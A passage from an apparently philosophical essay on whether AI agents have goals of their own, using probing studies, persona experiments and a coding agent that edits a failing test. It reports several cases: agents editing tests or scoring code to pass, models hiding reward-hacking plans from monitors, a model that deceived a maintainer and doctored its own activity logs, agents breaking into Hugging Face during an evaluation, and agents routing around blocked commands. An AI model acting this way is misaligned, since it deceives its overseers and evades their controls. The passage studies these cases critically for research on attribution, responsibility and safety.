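The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness on all four main tasks. Everitt and colleagues also had them build a tower that kept falling down, and the models that scored higher for goal-directedness were generally more likely to rebuild it, though the Gemini models did not fit this trend. This is good evidence for the behavioural account, because it suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait, distinct from capability. Rebuilding the tower also shows the persistence that Nagel thought was a mark of having a goal.

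These tasks were modest and the models date from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little about today's agents from the scores. But Kirgis and colleagues may have seen the same kind of weakness this year, when their research agents stopped exploring too early.

A low score could also mean that a model was pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. People make similar trade-offs when they are tired. The experiment measures effort only towards the goal in the prompt, so it can't show whether a model has goals that nobody gave it.

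More recent models have raised the opposite worry, that they will use abilities nobody wanted them to use. Fourie describes a case disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's then unreleased Mythos 5 invented several identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, the model altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, since deception was useful for the assigned task although nobody had programmed it. A behavioural account would count this behaviour as flexible pursuit of an end. But the testers set that end, so the case doesn't show that the model had one of its own.

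METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation was scored, rather than by stealing the answers.

### Goals inside the model

When nobody has stated a system's goal, its behaviour may be consistent with several goals. Researchers can then look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They often train a probe, a simple formula that reads specific information from the activations. For example, a probe might read the model's estimate of its position on a map.

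*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes with tests of behaviour. The agent performed well when the researchers changed the surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to reach one goal to reach another. But harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its performance. The probes recovered information about the goal's location and the agent's plans several steps ahead.

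A later study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), uses a similar setting to separate mistaken beliefs from poor choices. A language model has to move through a grid with walls and locked doors. Probes estimate where the model believes it is, and its past choices show which positions it seems to value. If it walks away from the exit, it may have misjudged its position, or judged it correctly and failed to act on that. An observer often can't distinguish these explanations from behaviour alone, but only the second would suggest that the model was not really pursuing the exit.

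A probe can find information that the model never uses, so finding a goal encoded in a model doesn't show that the model pursues it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) therefore also reports what happens when researchers use an internal state to influence a model's behaviour. Certain parts of the models, called attention heads, encode the next sub-goal in a programming task. This encoding can make a model carry out the same sub-goal in a different programming language. For example, if the next step in one program were to sort a list, the encoding could lead the model to write quite different text that also sorts a list. The model would reach the same end by different means, which is what Braithwaite meant by plasticity.

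Realists such as List hold that an agent needs internal states that encode how it would like things to be. The encoding at least partly meets this requirement, since it represents something that hasn't happened yet and helps bring it about. However, it concerns the next step in a task, and a person's goals usually last longer. Popa could also say that the sub-goal belongs to whoever asked for the program. A programmer could still find it useful to read such an encoding just before her coding agent edits a failing test. If the readout described changing the test's expected result, she could step in without first deciding whose sub-goal it was.

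### The model or the character it plays

Economists who infer preferences from choices normally assume that one person made all the choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this assumption is harder to make about language models, whose choices vary with the prompt. The survey recommends using tests of a model's preferences to diagnose a trained system, rather than treating the results as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

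A prompt can even change whose preferences a model seems to express. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and worked out a preference ranking for each. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. A model that can produce such different rankings on request doesn't hold all of them as its own. The helpful assistant that most users meet could also be a character, one that developers trained the model to play by default.

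In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, including Butlin, investigated how this works inside two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, calculated how much it seemed to favour each task, and trained a probe to predict this from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured preferences at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

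Gilg and colleagues then told Gemma to play an evil character. Harmful tasks had scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on the probe's scale when Gemma was acting as an assistant, but they scored 1.15 points higher when it played the evil character. The scores from a probe trained only on the content of the text didn't reverse, so the first probe seems to have picked up how favourably the model was treating the task at that moment. They also added the pattern they had found to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, which moved the chance that Gemma would choose the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

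The characters partly shared the pattern. The evil character's preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the assistant's, yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted them weakly but better than chance, with a correlation of 0.24. Adding the same pattern changed the choices of every character that Gilg and colleagues tried. In some open-ended conversations, it made the evil character more evil.

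The model therefore seems to reuse some of its machinery for preferences across characters, while the character affects what the model prefers. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single agent behind all the characters, with preferences of its own that they hide. Their probes might have missed one, but the simplest reading is that many of the preferences belong to the model in a particular role. A behavioural account can handle this by attributing a goal to the evil character for as long as the model plays it, much as we can explain a program's chess opening by the style of the player it is imitating.

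A prompt may not be able to make a model act like just any character. *ANIMASK* (2026) placed characters in simulated stories and compared their decisions with those the same model made without the character. At about 75% of the 2,824 decision points examined for each model, the model's default action already suited the character. A model could also describe its character's personality accurately in an interview and then make the same decision it would have made without the character. When a character's personality called for going beyond acceptable behaviour, five of the models did so 79 to 87% of the time, but a GPT model did so only 64% of the time.

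So the model does have some stable tendencies, and they limit what its characters do. These tendencies may come from the same training that produces the assistant, in which case they are further evidence of a default character rather than of someone behind it. Either way, a goal that disappears when the prompt changes is unlikely to be something the system maintains as part of itself. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a person can maintain an identity through habits, but a campaigner on hunger strike doesn't give up her goal because somebody asks her to play a different role.

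### Two agents that behave alike

The behavioural and historical accounts differ on models that learn by imitation, so an experiment to distinguish between the accounts could start with such models. Researchers would train one coding agent by reward, over many steps, to make tests pass. They would train another to imitate records of the first agent's work. Once the two behaved alike on familiar tasks, they would stop the training and block the usual ways to make the tests pass, while leaving an unfamiliar one open. They would use long tasks, vary the wording and the character in the prompt, and always let the agents decline.

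On the behavioural account, each agent has the goal of passing tests to the extent that it finds the new route. On Butlin's account, only the first agent can have that goal, because only the first learned from rewards. If only the first agent adapted, the two accounts would agree that the second lacks the goal, and we would have learned that training with rewards affects what an agent can do. If both adapted equally well, the accounts would still disagree about whether the second agent has the goal, but no longer about how it behaves.

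The researchers could also look for an internal state that encodes passing tests and replace it with one that encodes producing working code. If the agent then repaired code for the rest of the task, even where altering a test would be easier, List would have good evidence of a motivational state. If only the agent's next step changed, the researchers would have found a state that encodes that step, not a motivational state.

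Finally, they could tell each agent that its interest in passing tests came from a mistake in its training, and see whether it revised the goal and kept to the revision. In January 2025, Ward knew of no tests of whether AI systems can reflect on their goals and change them. He cited research in which models trained to make risky decisions could describe this tendency, although the training examples never mentioned it. A model that can describe a tendency may not be able to change it. But an agent that could do both would be more like the schoolboy who made his teacher's geometry problem his own, and less like a thermostat.

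### What no experiment can settle

Popa and Dennett could agree on every step the two agents took and every number they computed, and still disagree about who had the goal of passing the tests. More data wouldn't settle this, because Popa and Dennett disagree about what makes a goal someone's own.

An enactivist doesn't need the experiment, since engineers can already tell her that neither agent maintains itself. Even if one did, its success would not show that other agents must maintain themselves to have goals. Similarly, training records can show whether an agent meets Butlin's condition, but not whether the condition is the right one.

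Whether anything matters to a system is an even harder question. Gilg and colleagues call the pattern they found in Gemma evaluative, meaning that it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Searle would ask whether there is any conscious wanting behind it, and Jonas would ask whether anything is at stake for the model. Gilg and colleagues can make Gemma choose a task almost every time, but to find out whether Gemma minds, they would first need a theory of which physical processes involve minding, and their experiment doesn't test one.

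## How to attribute goals to an AI system

A programmer whose coding agent has edited a test has to describe what happened in an incident report, even though Popa and Dennett disagree about what makes a goal someone's own. She may want to warn her colleagues about what the agent will do next, explain why it edited the test, or say who should fix the problem. "The agent wanted the test to pass" may be good enough for one of these purposes and misleading for another.

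### The edited test

Suppose an online shop takes 10% off orders over £50. A test checks that a £60 order costs £54, and it fails because the program charges £60. A programmer tells a coding agent to make the test pass. The agent changes the expected price in the test from £54 to £60, runs the test and reports success. The programmer accepts the change without reading it, and the shop overcharges its customers for a week.

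Editing a test isn't wrong in itself. The edit in the shop's case was bad because the discount still applied. If the shop had ended the discount the day before, the same edit would have been good maintenance. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) sets agents the task of finding tests that a change to a program has made obsolete, including some that still pass but no longer check anything useful. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), coding agents changed at least one test file in 37% of 1,259 fixes to slow programs, and only three of those fixes removed tests.

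All sides can agree that the edit followed the programmer's instruction exactly but did not serve her purpose, which was a checkout that charges the right price.

These accounts disagree about whose goal the agent pursued. Popa would say it pursued the goals of the people who built and instructed it, but did so badly. Dennett would say it aimed at a passing test, provided this description also predicts what it does elsewhere. Butlin would ask whether its training had rewarded it for passing tests over many steps. An enactivist would say it pursued nothing, because it had nothing to maintain.

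The original test embodied the value of accuracy in van de Poel's sense, because someone designed it to catch wrong prices and it could do so. The edited test helps keep the wrong price in place, because it will now fail if anyone repairs the program. On Vaccari and Parente's account, the edit also realised the overcharging, although nobody aimed at it.

Morley could say that the agent didn't perform programming, so it couldn't perform it badly. On this view, it supplied a faulty part to a practice that people carry on, and the programmer programmed badly when she accepted the change unread. If the agent was a co-performer, as Kuijer suggests washing machines are, it did its share of the work badly. On Brandom's account, what happens next would matter more. If the programmer asks why the test uses 60, and the agent finds its mistake, restores the test and checks its other edits, it looks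 more like a poor practitioner than a faulty tool.

### What "it wants" can mean

A driver who ignores her satnav may say that it wants her back on the motorway. If she means that its next few instructions will lead there, she is making a good prediction. She may also mean that something inside the device represents where she is supposed to go and helps to produce the instructions. This is also true, because the satnav stores a destination and its instructions change if she changes it. But if she means that the satnav will be worse off if she drives to the beach instead, she has no evidence. It can calculate a route home from the beach just as easily, it doesn't maintain itself, and nobody has any reason to think it is conscious.

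People can use "the system wants X" to predict the system's behaviour, to explain that behaviour by an inner state, or to claim that the system has a stake in the outcome. Because the wording is the same in each case, it is easy to treat evidence for the prediction as evidence of a stake.

To justify the prediction, we need cases in which the supposed goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created such cases by altering tests to contradict the written description of the task. For example, a test might require the answer that 7 is not a prime number. They told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass the altered tests only by disobeying.

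GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these impossible tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a set of short programming puzzles. On another set of puzzles, its rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt included an instruction to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. A similar change of prompt lowered its rate on the software projects only from 66% to 54%. "GPT-5 wants to pass tests" is therefore a poor prediction unless we specify the kind of work and, for puzzles, the instructions in the prompt. Newer models may behave differently, but we will still need to state the conditions.

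To explain the edit by an inner state, we need evidence that something in the agent represents a passing test and helps to bring it about. The notes that many models write before they act provide some of this evidence. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) quotes notes in which OpenAI models, during training, planned to make a checking function always return "true". But he reports that when developers penalise such notes in training, models can learn to hide the plan and still carry it out. The notes are therefore not a reliable record of what guides a model.

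A better test is to change the internal state thought to explain the behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes. Rogero describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, trained assumptions into OpenAI's model o3 about what its users, its developers and the program grading it each preferred. When human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. This supports explaining o3's behaviour by what it represents about its grader. Rogero is summarising the study second-hand and works for MIRI, an institute that campaigns for restrictions on AI, but other researchers can repeat this kind of experiment.

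To say that the agent has something at stake, we need a theory of what makes things go well or badly for something, and evidence that the agent meets the theory's conditions. An enactivist would require a life to maintain, which the shop's agent doesn't have. Searle would require consciousness, and nobody has shown that the agent is conscious. Even a passionate argument from the agent against restoring the test wouldn't settle the matter, because it learned to write from people who did have something at stake.

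Cheong and colleagues ask whether an agent that edits a test to raise its score is deceiving anyone. On most accounts of deception, that depends on the agent's inner states, such as whether it expected the programmer to believe the result. They point out that a team doesn't need to know the answer, because a passing test is weaker evidence whenever the agent could have changed the test.

### Who answers for the overcharging

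Popa concludes that AI systems can't be morally responsible, because the goals they follow belong to people. She would look instead at how people designed and deployed the agent. In the shop's case, that could involve the company that trained it, the managers who introduced it and the programmer.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. As Popa reports his argument, the programmer of such a machine doesn't know exactly how the software works and can't check it for errors. The machine's behaviour comes to depend more on its surroundings than on its initial state, and no human can control each operation. It seems unfair to blame people for what they couldn't control. If the machine isn't responsible either, there is a "responsibility gap". According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), it is commonly acknowledged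 that denying machines moral agency leaves such a gap, so Popa's conclusion seems to create a problem.

Popa replies that the gap appears only if we leave out human goals. One of Matthias's examples is a toy robot that learns to run around the flat, collides with a child and injures her. The robot was serving its purpose of entertaining the child, but it broke another norm, that toys must not hurt children. Popa thinks its designers should have considered that norm when they designed and tested it. But she agrees with Matthias that we shouldn't blame people for things they couldn't fully control. She therefore gives a better account of who must make the next robot safer than of who is to blame for this injury.

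Other philosophers deliberately separate these questions. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate between fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it. Several constructive proposals fall between the two. Daniel Tigard emphasises the forward-looking responsibility to put things right. Trystan Goetze argues that people can be vicariously responsible for a machine because of their connection with it, perhaps as a parent pays for a window her child has broken. On either proposal, someone can owe the shop's customers a correction without deserving blame.

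*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". It argues that the capacity to govern oneself by norms is all-or-nothing, that systems built to optimise a score lack it, and that responsibility therefore falls on designers, deployers and operators. But an earthquake lacks this capacity too, and sometimes nobody is responsible for the damage it does. We also need a reason to hold particular people responsible, and the paper offers some, including the operators' duty to verify what the system produces.

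Another good reason in the shop's case is that people could have foreseen the problem. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had reported that models raised their scores by "modifying the tests or scoring code". *EvilGenie* (2025) then found that two popular coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, cheated openly on programming problems where they could edit the tests. Nobody could have predicted that the shop's agent would change a 54 to a 60, but the agent's maker, at least, should have known that it might change a test. Similarly, the owner of a bad-tempered dog should know that it might bite someone, even if they can't predict whom. Matthias's argument is stronger when a machine does a kind of thing that nobody has seen before.

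A more common problem may be that responsibility is spread over too many people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that it is hard to blame one individual when no user, developer or deployer fully controls an agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility may become too diffuse to have much effect. The programmer can point to the agent's maker, the maker to its terms of use, and the managers to the programmer.

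Cheong and colleagues suggest that teams name a human owner for test files, keep an agent's changes small enough for one reviewer to read, and record which agent and settings produced each change and who approved it. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this advice with software teams. Following this advice would make it easier to find someone who can answer for a change, but it would be unfair to hold that person responsible for everything if her managers gave her forty such changes to approve in one morning.

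### What follows for safety

Even if only people have goals, a coding agent may be more dangerous than a spanner. A torpedo with no purpose of its own can sink the submarine that fired it. Fourie, who denies that AI systems have ends of their own, still expects some of them to acquire resources or protect themselves.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, also doubt that AI agents have genuine agency but see a danger in them. They rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. A wrong answer may mislead its reader, but the same error can make an agent choose the wrong tool and spoil every later step.

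Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should not build systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set. Coding agents already write and run code, so whether they are acceptable by this standard depends largely on how firm their limits are.

Some measures help reduce cheating whether or not we think the agents have goals. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer succeed by editing them, though they could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

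Talking about goals can help developers choose such limits. If an agent had edited a test by accident, locking the file would probably be enough, but if its goal is to pass the test, we should expect it to look for another way. Rogero reports that when developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, their agents tried to get round the block with other commands. A developer who refuses on principle to say that an agent has a goal may block one method and forget the others.

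What a system represents may also matter for safety. Rogero describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed reduced this effect. This may be because it changes what a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating, but Rogero says researchers don't yet understand why the method works.

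### How goal talk can hide people

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, whom Popa cites, use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the part that people play in what AI systems do. This year, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's account, which Rogero summarises, the company had wanted to give its models a "Nerdy" personality, and the program it used to score their answers gave higher scores to those that mentioned mischievous creatures. The company then trained new models on some of the results. It would be natural to say that ChatGPT loved goblins, and this would have predicted its answers quite well, but it leaves out the people who could have changed the scoring.

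The same omission is more serious in the attack on Hugging Face. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for more than two months when a crash in early July revealed the exploitation. OpenAI removed the models' access, repaired the weaknesses and continued the training, and the attack followed within days. "The agents wanted to cheat" may be a useful warning about such models, but an incident report that gave only that explanation would omit OpenAI's decision to continue the training.

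Cheong and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether phrases such as "the agent decided" make readers hold companies less responsible. Until someone runs it, a cautious writer can also say what the people involved did, as in "We told the agent only to make the test pass, it changed the test, and Maria approved the change."

### Kinds and degrees of agency

In August 2026, Fourie proposed a typology of what kind of agent an AI system might be. Most writers on AI agency ask instead whether a system is an agent, or how much of one it is. The typology has three dimensions, nature, mode and locus, which give eight combinations. An agent's nature may be moral, which concerns its inner motives, or legal, which concerns its ability to create or change rights and duties by acting. Its mode may be individual or collective, and its locus human or non-human.

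| Nature | Mode | Locus | Example | Fourie's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Individual | Human | An adult | Conventional |
| Legal | Individual | Human | An adult signing a contract | Conventional |
| Legal | Collective | Non-human | A corporation | Conventional |
| Moral | Collective | Human | A nation blamed for atrocities | Contested |
| Legal | Collective | Human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
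| Moral | Collective | Non-human | A company with moral duties | Contested |
| Legal | Individual | Non-human | An animal or AI system with legal duties | Controversial |
| Moral | Individual | Non-human | An AI system with moral duties | Controversial |

The typology is most useful for separating legal from moral agency. A company, for example, can sign a contract even if nobody knows whether it can have a conscience. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, but suggests considering legal agency for systems whose harmful behaviour we can't adequately attribute to a particular human decision. Legal agency would add to the responsibility of developers and owners, not replace it.

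But a company can pay damages because it owns property. A coding agent with legal duties and no money couldn't refund customers, and its maker might try to avoid liability by blaming it, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. The categories are also broad. They seem to group a swarm of AI agents with corporations, though hardly anyone would call the swarm's legal agency conventional.

Fourie also discusses accounts designed to measure how agentic a system is, which is not the typology's purpose. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders describe increasingly demanding features of agency, from interaction through autonomy to adaptability. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel instead give each system a profile, with separate entries for its autonomy, its power to affect things, the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks.

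For prediction and safety, a profile is better than a single scale or a yes-or-no answer. A thermostat runs all winter without supervision but has only one simple task, while a chess program deals with far more complicated problems but can't move until its opponent does. Ranking them on one scale would hide these differences. From a profile of the shop's agent, the managers would see that it can alter both the prices and the tests that check them. They might want to change that whatever they think about the agent's goals.

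Some questions still need a yes-or-no answer. *Agency and Architectural Limits* argues that degrees of agency describe how well agents use capacities they already have. This is plausible for blame, since a person can be partly to blame only if she can be blamed at all. The customers' question is simpler, because they only want to know whether the shop owes them a refund. The shop owes them £6 on every £60 order, whatever the agent's profile.
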